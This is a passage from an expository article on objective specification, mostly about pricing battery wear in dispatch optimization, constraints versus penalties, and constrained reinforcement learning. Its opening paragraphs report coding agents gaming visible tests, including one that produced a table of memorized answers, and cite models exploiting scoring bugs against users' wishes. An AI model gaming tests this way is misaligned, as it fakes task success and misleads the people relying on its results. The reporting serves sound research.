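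Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) also study omitted requirements in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, which the specification required. Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones.

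One likely reason is that a language model can read the specification and supply what the score leaves out, whereas a battery optimizer has only its objective. But the comparison doesn't separate this from ability, since a weaker model may be unable to build a program whose parts work together. Reading the specification also isn't enough, because even the strongest models had a gap between visible and hidden results. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports models that exploited scoring bugs even though they could tell that users didn't want this.

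Further optimization didn't close the gap either. In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, the agent produced a table of memorized answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

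Zhao and colleagues then added tests of combined features to the visible set, in effect writing the omitted requirement into the objective. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for a database task, but it grew by 25 points for the compiler, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting requirements for the same code.

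## Modeling degradation as a cost in the objective

The degradation penalty introduced earlier, $wQ$, multiplies a price $w$ by the capacity lost, $Q$. Modelers often base the price on the cost of a new battery. Predicting $Q$ is harder, because the software needs an estimate for every schedule it considers. Formulas for $Q$ range from a single number to a simulation of lithium moving through the electrodes. An optimizer accounts only for the kinds of damage its formula includes, so the choice of formula affects how it uses the battery.

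### A fixed price per unit of energy

The simplest formula charges the same amount for every unit of energy the battery delivers:

$$C = c \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t\,\Delta t.$$

The usual way to find $c$ is to divide the cost of the battery by the energy it will deliver over its life. *Averaging favors MPC* (2025), a study of home batteries, uses a €4,000 battery whose warranty promises at least 60% of the original capacity until it has delivered 42,690 kWh. The study assumes that the owner can then sell it for €400, so

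$$c = \frac{4000 - 400}{42{,}690} \approx 0.084 \text{ euros per kWh}.$$

The dispatch problem stays linear and solves as quickly as before. A trade is worthwhile only if its revenue, minus the cost of charging, exceeds the price $c$ per MWh sold. In the earlier example, the midday cycle earns about $24.47 per MWh sold after charging costs, and the night cycle earns $2.35. Any $c$ between the two drops the night cycle and keeps the midday one, so a rough estimate is enough on such a day. The home battery's price of €84 per MWh would leave the grid battery idle.

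The formula leaves out aging at rest and the effect of cycle depth, which can be large. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) cites a small NMC cell that lasts for more than 50,000 cycles if each one uses 10% of its capacity, but only 500 if each one uses all of it. The gently cycled cell moves ten times as much energy over its life, so no single value of $c$ suits both cases.

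### Pricing cycles by depth

The depth of a cycle is the share of the battery's capacity that it uses. For NMC cells, Xu and colleagues use the damage function

$$\Phi(\delta) = 5.24 \times 10^{-4}\,\delta^{2.03},$$

where $\delta$ is the depth and $\Phi$ is the share of the battery's life that one cycle uses up. At a depth of 0.8 it gives about 1/3,000, which matches a battery rated for 3,000 such cycles.

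The exponent is close to 2, so damage grows roughly with the square of depth. Under an exact square law, one cycle of depth 0.8 does $0.8^2 = 0.64$ units of damage, and eight cycles of depth 0.1 do $8 \times 0.1^2 = 0.08$. Both patterns move the same amount of energy, but the single deep cycle does eight times as much damage.

Real schedules rarely consist of neat cycles, so the software first has to identify the cycles within them. The standard method is rainflow counting, which engineers developed to study fatigue in structures under repeated stress. It reduces the schedule to its turning points, where the battery switches between charging and discharging, and then compares three successive changes in the state of charge. If the middle change is no larger than either neighbor, the method counts it as a full cycle, deletes its two end points and repeats the comparison on the remaining points.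 When it finds no more full cycles, it counts each remaining change as a half-cycle.

Suppose a battery discharges from 90% to 40%, recharges to 60% when the price dips, discharges to 10% and finally recharges to 90%. The first three changes are 50, 20 and 50 percentage points. The middle one is the smallest, so it counts as a full cycle of depth 0.2. Deleting its end points leaves a discharge from 90% to 10% and a recharge back to 90%. Xu and colleagues attribute all the wear to discharging, so this pair counts as one cycle of depth 0.8. Under the square law, the total damage is $0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68$. A cruder method that started a new cycle at every recharge would give a total of 0.50, because it would count two discharges of 50 points and miss the overall drop of 80 points.

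Rainflow counting is a procedure with no closed formula, so a linear program can't include it directly. Xu and colleagues approximate it by dividing the battery's capacity into $J$ equal layers and giving each layer its own price per unit of energy discharged:

$$c_j = \frac{R}{\eta_d E}\,J\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{j}{J}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{j-1}{J}\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the cost of replacing the battery's cells and $\eta_d$ is the discharging efficiency. With four layers and a square law, the prices are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 times the average price of a full discharge. The solver uses the cheapest available layer first, so a shallow cycle uses only cheap energy and a deep one reaches the expensive layers. Xu and colleagues prove that the total approaches the rainflow cost as the number of layers grows. With 16 layers, the error in their simulations was negligible.

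The test simulated a 12.5 MWh battery using New England's 2015 prices, which the software was given in advance. Cells cost $300,000 per MWh to replace. With one layer, the method reduces to a fixed price of about $165 per MWh. With 16 layers, the price ranges from about $10 per MWh for the shallowest layer to $325 for the deepest. The table shows a year's profit after subtracting the cost of wear, and the share of battery life that cycling used up.

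| | No cost | Fixed price | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | −$775,000, 24.4% | $0, 0% | $10,000, 0.3% |
| Five-minute market | −$2,101,300, 77.0% | $222,500, 2.2% | $276,300, 2.6% |

In the day-ahead market, where prices are steady, the fixed price kept the battery idle all year. In the more volatile five-minute market, where the battery also earned money by holding energy in reserve, the layered cost brought in 24% more profit than the fixed price. Including any cost at all brought a far larger gain than choosing the layered cost over the fixed price. The comparison tested only one fixed price, based on the average cost of a full-depth cycle, and a lower one might have done better.

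A fixed price on wear can also be too low. In *A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2017) simulated a battery that earned money by following a frequency regulation signal and paid a fine for deviating from it. Adding a fixed price on wear did not change how the battery followed the signal, probably because the fine always exceeded the price of the wear. The year's wear came to $207,200 at the fixed price, but $300,100 by rainflow counting. When the objective included the rainflow cost, the battery avoided the deepest swings. Its expected life rose from 6 to 11.1 months, and its yearly profit rose from $137,900 to $176,000.

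### Why convexity matters

Shi and colleagues' main result is a proof that the rainflow cost is convex whenever the damage function is. Write $f(s)$ for the cost of a schedule $s$, described by its state of charge over time. For any two schedules $s_1$ and $s_2$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(\lambda s_1 + (1-\lambda)s_2) \le \lambda f(s_1) + (1-\lambda) f(s_2).$$

The rainflow cost of a weighted average of two schedules is never more than the same weighted average of their costs. For example, if one schedule charges the battery whenever the other discharges it by the same amount, their equally weighted average leaves the battery at rest, which has zero rainflow cost. More generally, movements in opposite directions partly cancel and leave shallower cycles. The proof builds up each schedule one step at a time and shows that the inequality still holds after each one.

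Many solvers work by making small improvements until none is left. If the cost is nonconvex, they can stop at a schedule that is better than any similar one but far from the best. This can't happen when the cost is convex and the revenue keeps the whole problem convex, because a schedule that no small change can improve is then the best overall. The rainflow cost still has kinks, where its slope is not unique, at moments that belong to two cycles at once. Shi and colleagues give an algorithm that handles these kinks and gets as close to the best schedule as the user wants, provided that its steps are small enough.

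*End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) calls the rainflow cost nonconvex, even though its damage function is the convex one from Xu and colleagues. Its cost may differ slightly from the one Shi and colleagues describe, because it counts only discharging half-cycles, while theirs counts half-cycles in both directions. Either way, the paper's full problem is nonconvex because it includes on-off variables for charging, discharging and resting.

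Rainflow counting is also useful for checking a schedule afterwards. *Hidden Degradation Costs in Energy-Cost-Only HEMS Optimisation* (2026) simulates a British home whose battery schedule minimizes only the energy bill, then estimates the wear from the resulting cycles. Across nine combinations of battery and solar panel size, the wear cost exceeded the savings by up to 1,060%.

The rainflow method also leaves out some degradation. A battery that stays full for a week has no turning points, so its rainflow cost is zero. A cycle between 100% and 80% costs the same as one between 30% and 10%, unless the modeler adds a term for the level of charge.

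### Fitted curves and calendar aging

To include aging at rest, modelers fit curves to laboratory measurements, usually with separate terms for time and use. In their 2017 simulation, Reniers and colleagues used a published formula of this kind:

$$Q = E\left(\alpha\,\tau^{0.75} + \beta\sqrt{A}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the time elapsed and $A$ is the total charge that has moved in and out of the battery. The first term is calendar aging and the second is cycle aging. The factor $\alpha$ depends on temperature and average voltage, and $\beta$ depends on voltage and on how far the state of charge strays from its average.

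A calendar term affects dispatch only if it depends on something the controller can change. If it depends on time alone, it adds the same amount to the cost of every schedule, so the best schedule stays the same. In the formula above, the calendar term depends on average voltage, which rises with the state of charge, so leaving the battery full raises a schedule's cost.

Dispatch also depends on how the model combines calendar and cycle aging. *Evaluation of Energy- and Capacity-Market Revenues from Lithium-ion Battery Systems* (2020) treats calendar aging as the minimum capacity the battery loses, however little it cycles. Adding calendar aging therefore made the simulated battery cycle more, since it would lose that capacity anyway. The study puts net revenue at $4,185 a year for a 1 MWh battery, compared with an estimate of $10,675 that ignores degradation. But Kumtepeli and colleagues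 add calendar and cycle aging together, and if that is closer to the truth, a calendar minimum assigns no degradation cost to some cycling that does wear the battery.

Fitted curves are reliable only under conditions similar to those of the tests used to fit them. When Reniers and colleagues compared the formula with a second set of measurements, it predicted almost the same wear for every kind of cycle, but the cells had aged at different rates. The formula relies on average voltage, which was similar across the tests because all the cycles centered on half charge.

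The square root also makes the first 100 units of charge do as much damage as the next 300, so the same use adds more wear early in a battery's life than later. This makes the cost nonconvex. Kumtepeli and colleagues avoid this by using simplified curves that don't change over time and approximating the curved parts with flat pieces, chosen to keep the problem convex and free of on-off variables.

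### A physical model of the cell

The most detailed model in the 2017 simulation is the single-particle model, which represents each electrode as one sphere. Lithium diffuses through the spheres and reacts at their surfaces. Reniers and colleagues added equations for temperature and for the film that grows on the graphite. Their model tracks 13 quantities, compared with one for the bucket model.

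Its degradation cost is the lithium lost to the film multiplied by a price. The rate of loss comes from the chemistry of the side reaction. In the version that Holtorf and Shin (2026) use in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, the current consumed by the film is

$$i_{\text{film}} = k\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{F}{RT}\,\eta\right),$$

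where $k$ is a rate constant, $F$ and $R$ are physical constants, $T$ is the temperature and $\eta$ is the graphite's voltage relative to the level that drives the reaction. As the battery fills, $\eta$ falls and the film grows faster. At 25 °C, a fall of about 18 millivolts doubles the rate. Fast charging lowers the voltage further. The current never reaches zero, so the model also includes aging at rest without a separate calendar term.

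The single-particle model predicted measured capacity with an average error of about 5%, compared with 6% for the fitted curve and 11% for the bucket model. But it models only one of the processes that age a battery. Reniers and colleagues warn that it underestimates damage at low charge, at high power and in the cold.

### Six runs of one simulated battery

Reniers and colleagues paired each battery model with its own degradation formula. The bucket model used a simple penalty on energy and peak power, as in the later experiment, an electrical circuit model used the fitted curve, and the single-particle model used the film equations. They planned a year of trading twice with each model, first to maximize revenue alone and then to maximize profit, or revenue minus the predicted cost of degradation. The battery was a pack of 750 small cells holding about 7 kWh, and the prices were Belgium's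 from 2014.

The researchers then ran all six plans on the single-particle model, which stood in for a real battery. The table shows the results for the year.

| Model and goal | Revenue | Degradation cost | Profit | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket, revenue only | €75.93 | €49.60 | €26.32 | 2.04% |
| Bucket, profit | €59.77 | €20.14 | €39.63 | 0.83% |
| Circuit, revenue only | €82.04 | €47.02 | €35.02 | 1.93% |
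| Circuit, profit | €14.27 | €3.81 | €10.47 | 0.16% |
| Single-particle, revenue only | €108.35 | €66.95 | €41.40 | 2.75% |
| Single-particle, profit | €85.82 | €13.42 | €72.41 | 0.55% |

With revenue as the only goal, the battery lost the most capacity under the most accurate model, 2.75% compared with 2.04% under the simplest. The bucket model's plans set power levels higher than a real cell could safely accept, so the researchers scaled them down until they used only about 65% of the capacity. This kept the battery away from high charge, where the film grows fastest. The single-particle plans needed no such margin and used nearly the whole range.

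This ranking depends on the safety margin. In an appendix, Reniers and colleagues removed the margin and let the battery follow each plan until it reached a voltage limit, then held it there. The bucket model's revenue-only plan lost 5.07% and the single-particle model's lost 3.92%. In Reniers's later thesis, the more accurate model's plan again did far more damage. Adding the degradation cost had a much more stable effect, cutting the single-particle model's loss from 2.75% to 0.55% with the safety margin and from 3.92% to 0.56% without it.

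The 175% increase in profit mentioned earlier is from the first row of the table to the last, so it reflects both a better model and the addition of a degradation cost. The increase over the bucket model that already had a degradation cost is 83%.

Even that is probably too high, because the single-particle model was used both to make one of the plans and to evaluate them all. Any damage it leaves out was also missing from the evaluation, and its own plans were tested on exactly the battery they were designed for. Reniers and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and their later year-long experiment removed it by using real cells. In the simulation, the single-particle plan earned 44% more revenue than the bucket plan with a degradation cost and lost about a third less capacity. In the laboratory, the cells run with the physics-based model earned 17% more than those run with the simple penalty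 and again lost about a third less capacity. The comparison is loose because the cells and charge ranges differed, but it suggests that the simulation exaggerated the gain in revenue more than the saving in capacity.

### When the predicted cost is too high

Adding the fitted curve to the circuit model reduced profit from €35.02 to €10.47. The curve overstated degradation, so the software left the battery nearly idle. This avoided about €43 of wear but gave up about €68 of revenue.

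The researchers had already divided $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by five, because the original formula made wear look so expensive that the battery would not have traded at all. The square root still made early use look costly, and the battery traded more as the curve flattened over the year. Reniers and colleagues suspect that the curve would work better in a plan covering the whole year, because using the battery early lowers the predicted cost of using it later. A two-day plan includes the high initial cost but almost none of that later benefit.

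An owner who looked only at battery health would have chosen this plan because it lost the least capacity of the six, 0.16%. The mistake results in lost revenue, which is harder to notice than a worn-out battery.

Overstating the cost of wear can still be better than leaving it out. Without the safety margin, the circuit model's revenue-only plan damaged the battery so much that it lost €30.47 over the year, while the plan with the overstated cost made €12.83. How much harm the overstatement does depends on how much damage the battery would suffer if the plan ignored wear. In the main simulation, ignoring wear cost less than being too cautious.

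### What finer models cost to compute

The single-particle model, with 10,752 variables to optimize, took about six hours to plan one week, roughly ten times as long as the circuit model. Six hours is acceptable for research, but some markets need decisions in seconds. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2017) note in *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* that the full equations for battery aging take several seconds to solve, while a regulation signal can arrive every two seconds.

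Optimization with simpler degradation costs is now fast enough for daily planning. *Optimal Day-Ahead Scheduling of Fast EV Charging Station With Multi-Stage Battery Degradation* (2026) reports that scheduling a charging station's battery for the next day takes about five seconds with a fitted degradation model.

Speed matters more for a large fleet. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues trained a neural network to schedule home batteries, with the rainflow cost as part of the training objective. Training normally requires the slope of the cost at every time step, but the rainflow cost has a useful slope only at the turning points. The researchers therefore averaged that slope with the slope of a smoother cost that penalizes every change in charge. The network scheduled ten batteries for a year in 62 seconds, compared with 9.7 hours for a conventional solver, with a performance gap of 3.33%.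 The conventional solver needed only about ten seconds per battery per day, so the owner of a single battery would gain little from the extra speed. The network's training objective also doesn't account for calendar aging, because the rainflow cost has no term for it.

One approach to physical models is to replace their equations with a fast approximation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Degradation-Aware Model Predictive Control for Battery Swapping Stations under Energy Arbitrage*, for a simulated station where drivers exchange empty car batteries for charged ones. They ran the single-particle model many times in advance and fitted a statistical model to the results, which cut the computing time for each hourly decision to 20–40 seconds. Over 180 days, the station's losses were 76% of those under a simple charging rule. With a controller that used a cruder battery model and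 priced wear by the square of power, losses were 98.6% of those under the simple rule.

Most of that difference had little to do with degradation. The total includes fines for handing out batteries with too little charge, which the cruder controller often did. Its batteries lost 83% as much capacity as those under the simple rule, compared with 80% for the physics-based controller. Weighting wear more heavily brought the physics-based controller's figure down to 70%, but raised its losses to 85% of the simple rule's.

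Holtorf and Shin do most of the computation before the battery starts trading. They work backward from the end of the battery's life, calculating what the battery is still worth at each level of health and charge. During operation, the software plans only one market interval at a time and uses these values to account for the future. In simulations with French market data from 2021, this method earned at least 10% more over the battery's life than policies that put a constant price on lost capacity. All the policies used the same single-particle model, so the gain came from better estimates of what remaining capacity and stored energy were worth.

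## Constraints versus penalties

A degradation penalty requires the owner to set a price for wear. A cap of one cycle a day rules out the night cycle without the owner setting that price, but any cap that blocks a profitable trade still implies one, which the owner can find using constrained optimization. A penalty at that price often leads to the same dispatch as the cap. The two differ once electricity prices change, and in some problems no price can reproduce the cap's dispatch.

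### Limits on battery use

Early research on protecting batteries limited or penalized proxies for degradation. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen, 2026) lists power, daily cycles, depth of discharge, the range of charge and total charge moved through the cells. The most common limits are linear inequalities, so the dispatch problem remains a linear program. In the table, $N$ is the number of full equivalent cycles the owner allows.

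| Limit | Example | Wear it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $c_t \le P/2$ and $d_t \le P/2$ | Slow, deep cycles and resting full |
| Charge range | $0.1E \le s_t \le 0.9E$ | Any number of cycles inside the range |
| Cycles | $\sum_t d_t\,\Delta t \le N E$ | Resting full |

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (2024) trains an agent to trade under a daily cycle cap, which fits the battery's designed lifetime and the manufacturer's guarantee. The agent's reward has no term for wear. A backup controller overrides the agent's discharge actions once the day's cycles are used up.

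A warranty can also serve as a budget. The warranty on the home battery in the previous section lasted until the battery had delivered 42,690 kWh, which is about 11.7 kWh a day over ten years.

Some limits protect another use of the battery and are unrelated to wear. In *Optimal Battery Charge Scheduling For Revenue Stacking Under Operational Constraints* (2023), a battery that mainly provides backup power can also trade, but it must hold enough charge at certain times. CAISO's minimum charge requirement in the summer of 2022 worked the same way.

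Xu and colleagues object to daily caps because a battery that serves several markets needs to cycle irregularly, sometimes more than once a day. They would treat wear as an operating cost instead. A yearly cap meets part of this objection, since the owner can save cycles when prices are steady and use them when prices are volatile. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly concludes that firms should be able to save pollution permits for later if the pollutant accumulates in the environment. Battery wear also accumulates, so the total usually matters more than the day it occurs.

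A yearly cap is harder to use, though, because a controller that plans only two days ahead doesn't account for later months and could use up the whole allowance by spring. It needs some way to compare the value of a cycle today with the value of one in December.

### The price implied by a budget

Suppose the owner allows a total capacity loss of $B$ over the battery's life. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen put the usual figure at 20% to 30% of the original capacity. Let $x_t$ be the schedule for day $t$, $f_t(x_t)$ its revenue and $b_t(x_t)$ the capacity it uses up. The owner's problem is

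$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t(x_t) \le B.$$

Only the budget connects one day to another, provided that the battery ends each day at a set level of charge. The Lagrangian replaces the budget with a charge $\mu \ge 0$ on every unit of wear above $B$, and a matching credit for every unit below it:

$$L(x,\mu) = \sum_t f_t(x_t) - \mu\Big(\sum_t b_t(x_t) - B\Big) = \sum_t \big[f_t(x_t) - \mu\, b_t(x_t)\big] + \mu B.$$

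The last term, $\mu B$, is the same for every schedule. Maximizing the Lagrangian therefore means maximizing $f_t(x_t) - \mu\, b_t(x_t)$ separately on each day. This is the penalized objective from earlier, with $\mu$ as the penalty weight.

Now suppose that at some price $\mu^*$ the best daily schedules, $x^*$, use exactly the budget. Then no schedule within the budget earns more. For any such schedule $x$,

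$$\sum_t f_t(x_t) \;\le\; L(x,\mu^*) \;\le\; L(x^*,\mu^*) \;=\; \sum_t f_t(x^*_t).$$

The first step holds because $x$ stays within the budget, so the penalty term in the Lagrangian cannot lower the objective. The second holds because $x^*$ maximizes the Lagrangian. The final equality holds because $x^*$ uses exactly $B$, so the penalty term is zero.

The same reasoning shows that if the owner loosens the budget slightly, the best possible revenue rises by at most $\mu^*$ per unit, and if the owner tightens it slightly, revenue falls by at least $\mu^*$ per unit. When revenue changes smoothly with the budget, the two rates are equal, and $\mu^*$ is the extra revenue from one more unit of permitted wear. Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen call it the opportunity cost of degradation, because a unit of wear used today cannot be used on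 a more profitable day.

A wear budget that never binds has a shadow price of zero. Developers often have financing for a limited period, such as five years, even if the battery could last 15 years with gentle use. If unrestricted trading would leave some of the budget unspent by the end of that period, reducing wear is worth nothing to the developer. The year-long experiment suggests that leftover budget would be unusual, since its revenue-only cells lost 14% of their capacity.

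Discounting makes the price of wear rise over time. If a euro earned on day $t$ is worth $\delta_t$ euros today, the price of wear on that day is $\mu/\delta_t$, which grows as $\delta_t$ shrinks. *The Economic End of Life of Electrochemical Energy Storage* (2018) uses a condition of this form, setting the revenue from the last unit of each day's wear equal to $\mu/\delta_t$.

A controller that plans two days ahead can respect a fifteen-year budget if it uses the right price. But that price depends on electricity markets years from now, so the owner has to estimate it. Kumtepeli and colleagues describe a common shortcut, which is to divide the battery's cost by the capacity it will have lost at the end of its life, although the price derived above doesn't depend on the battery's cost.

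### Five days and two cycles

A small example shows how a cap and a price compare. A battery can run one cycle on each of five days, with margins of €10, €20, €30, €40 and €50 after charging costs. Every cycle causes the same wear, and the budget is two cycles.

The best choice within the budget is to run on the €40 and €50 days, for a total of €90. Any price between €30 and €40 per cycle leads to the same choice, because only those two days earn more than the price. The shadow price is a range because the battery can only run whole cycles. A third cycle would add €30, while giving up one of the two would lose at least €40.

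Suppose the owner picks a price of €35, and the margins then double or halve.

| Margins | Cap of two cycles | Price of €35 per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| €10 to €50 | 2 cycles, €90 | 2 cycles, €90 |
| Doubled, €20 to €100 | 2 cycles, €180 | 4 cycles, €280 |
| Halved, €5 to €25 | 2 cycles, €45 | 0 cycles, €0 |

After the margins double, the cap's shadow price lies between €60 and €80. A fixed price of €35 is too low to enforce the budget, so the battery runs twice as many cycles as the owner planned.

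Whether this is a mistake depends on why the margins doubled. The two extra cycles earn €40 and €60, so together they are profitable if wear costs less than €50 a cycle. If the high margins last only a week, the value of later cycles hardly changes, so €35 is still about right. After subtracting the cost of wear, the battery with the price makes €140 and the capped one €110. If the margins have doubled for good, later cycles are worth more too, say €70 each. The battery with the price then earns €280 but uses up €280 of its future revenue, while the capped battery makes €40 after wear.

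When margins halve, the cap allows two cycles that earn €45 in total. If each still costs €35 in wear, the owner loses €25. A controller with no penalty for wear would still run both cycles, because its objective includes the revenue but not the wear.

### Choosing before costs are known

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) analyzes this choice for a planner regulating an activity such as pollution. The planner can order a quantity or set a price and let producers respond. If the planner knows all the costs and benefits, the two methods give the same result. Weitzman also argues that neither is easier to get right, because finding the best price takes the same information as finding the best quantity. The methods differ only when the planner must commit to one under uncertainty.

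Weitzman's model treats the regulated quantity $q$ as a good, so it counts clean air instead of pollution. Producing the good costs $C(q)$ and brings benefits $B(q)$. For a battery, the good would be preserved capacity. Its cost is the revenue the owner gives up by cycling less, and its benefit is what the capacity will earn later.

Let $\hat q$ be the quantity at which expected marginal cost equals expected marginal benefit. Suppose marginal cost turns out to be higher than expected by $\alpha$, a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The producer still makes $\hat q$ under a quantity order, but cuts output by $\alpha/C''$ under a price, where $C''$ is the slope of marginal cost.

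If marginal benefit were constant, this cut would gain $\alpha^2/(2C'')$, because the producer stops making units that cost more than they are worth. But marginal benefit usually rises as the good becomes scarcer, which means its slope $B''$ is negative. This changes the result by $B''\alpha^2/(2C''^2)$, a loss. Averaging over the possible errors gives the advantage of a price over a quantity:

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''} + \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(C'' + B'').$$

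The price does better than the quantity when marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and worse when it is less steep. The formula is an approximation for moderate errors. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) uses the same rule to choose the tool for each of several jurisdictions, even when they affect one another's pollution.

One of Weitzman's examples is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would leave the number uncertain, and too few would be a disaster. The benefit of cleaner water may also change sharply at the point where a river becomes unfit for swimming. In such cases a fixed quantity is safer. Weitzman suspects that a price can cause a large error in more situations than a quantity can, since a nearly flat marginal cost or a sharply changing marginal benefit is enough.

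With ordinary battery wear, a few extra cycles this week barely change the value of the next unit of remaining life. The marginal benefit of avoiding wear is therefore nearly flat, and a penalty works well. Near a warranty limit, one more cycle might void the warranty, which favors a hard cap on cycles.

The formula also assumes that errors in cost and benefit are independent. Weitzman shows that when the two rise together, the case for setting a quantity rather than a price is stronger, because a producer facing a fixed price cuts output just when it is most valuable. For a battery, a permanent doubling of margins raises both the cost of resting today and the benefit, which is what the preserved capacity will earn later, while a one-week price spike raises only the cost.

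A price has another advantage when many producers have different costs, because those with lower costs supply more. With a single price on wear, the batteries in a fleet that face the largest gaps in electricity prices would cycle most, while identical caps would hold them to the same limit as the rest. The choice between a price and a cap matters less if the owner can revise it often.

### When no price matches the cap

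The Lagrangian argument depends on a price that leads the controller to use exactly the budget, and such a price may not exist. Suppose a battery can rest, run a shallow cycle that earns €10 and causes one unit of wear, or run a deep cycle that earns €30 and causes two units. With a budget of one unit, the shallow cycle is the best choice, but no price per unit of wear leads the controller to choose it. Below €15 the deep cycle scores highest, and above €15 resting does. At exactly €15, resting and the deep cycle both score zero, while the shallow cycle scores −€5.

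The problem is not convex, because the second unit of wear earns more than the first. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give a continuous version:

$$\min_{0 \le x \le \pi/2} \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \le \epsilon,$$

with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. As $x$ increases, the objective improves but the constrained quantity grows, so the best allowed point is where $\sin x = \epsilon$. The penalized version minimizes $\cos x + c \sin x$. For any fixed $c$, this curve is shaped like a hill, so its lowest point is always at an end of the range. If $c$ is below 1, the solution is $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the constraint. If $c$ is above 1, the solution is $x = 0$, which gives up far more of the objective than the constraint requires.

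Repetition makes this less of a problem for batteries. Over two days with a budget of two units, a deep cycle on one day and rest on the other earns €30, while two shallow cycles earn €20. The gaps left by all-or-nothing daily choices tend to matter little when one budget covers thousands of days. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen allow for discrete choices, such as whether to enter a market, and find that a well-chosen daily price on wear still performs well.

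Another fix is to charge only for wear above the limit. In the one-day example, a charge of €21 on each unit beyond the first leaves the shallow cycle's score at €10 and reduces the deep cycle's to €9. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism because the penalties keep the limit in the problem. Over a longer period, the controller would have to track how much wear has already accumulated.

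Rare violations cause a different difficulty. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for enforcing rules on AI agents as they run, considers an agent choosing between a safe action that earns nothing and a risky one. The risky action earns $G$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and breaks a rule with probability $\varepsilon$, which brings a penalty $M$. The agent prefers the risk whenever

$$(1-\varepsilon)G - \varepsilon M > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon < \frac{G}{G+M}.$$

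If an action gains €1,000 and a violation carries a penalty of €1 million, the agent takes any risk of violation below about 0.1%. For every finite penalty, some risk is small enough to be worth taking. A constraint that sets the allowed probability of a violation to zero rules out the risky action however much it earns.

The example depends on choosing the risk after the penalty. If the designer knows the risk is 0.05%, a €2 million penalty is enough to deter the agent. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a more general result. If the agent tracks its accumulated costs and the reward includes a penalty for every run that breaks a limit, every optimal policy satisfies the constraints once the penalty weight exceeds some finite value.

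So a large enough penalty often exists, but the designer may not know how large it has to be. Besanson adds that very large penalties make the reward signal numerically hard to learn from. A zero-probability constraint requires knowing only whether an action has any chance of breaking the rule. But it can be impossible to satisfy, because in many real settings every useful action carries some risk.

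### Constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's task as a Markov decision process. The agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with a limit. In the notation of Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, the agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

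$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every cost } i.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the same kind of total for cost $i$, and $d_i$ is the limit on that total. Because the limits apply to expected totals, a policy can exceed them in some runs if it stays far enough below them in others. Rules that must hold in every run need a stricter form of constraint.

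A common way to solve such problems is to learn the penalty weights during training. Each cost has a weight $\lambda_i$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates it:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_{c_i}(\pi) - d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays under it. In effect, the algorithm searches for the shadow price.

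In the doctoral thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) tested whether constraints make it easier to specify what an agent should do. In a simulated, video-game-like arena, an agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. Roy and colleagues first tried fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

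When the marker requirement was the only one, all seven agents met it, and many also did well at the goal. With the lava requirement added, only two of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer or better-designed search might have found one, but each attempt required training another agent.

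The constrained version used costs that equal 1 when a behavior occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The average cost is then the share of time the agent spends on that behavior, so a designer can directly set a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time". Agents trained with one constraint at a time met the limit and learned the task.

With five constraints at once, the agent satisfied all five but failed at the task, settling into a trivial behavior that it could not leave without breaking a constraint. Roy and colleagues added a sixth constraint, that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent fell short of that rate, the weight on this constraint also strengthened the main reward. The agent then learned to reach its goal and satisfy the other constraints in a single run of ten million steps. The 343 penalty runs had used three million steps each, about a billion in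 total. The method also worked with four constraints in a larger simulated world, where training took up to 50 million steps.

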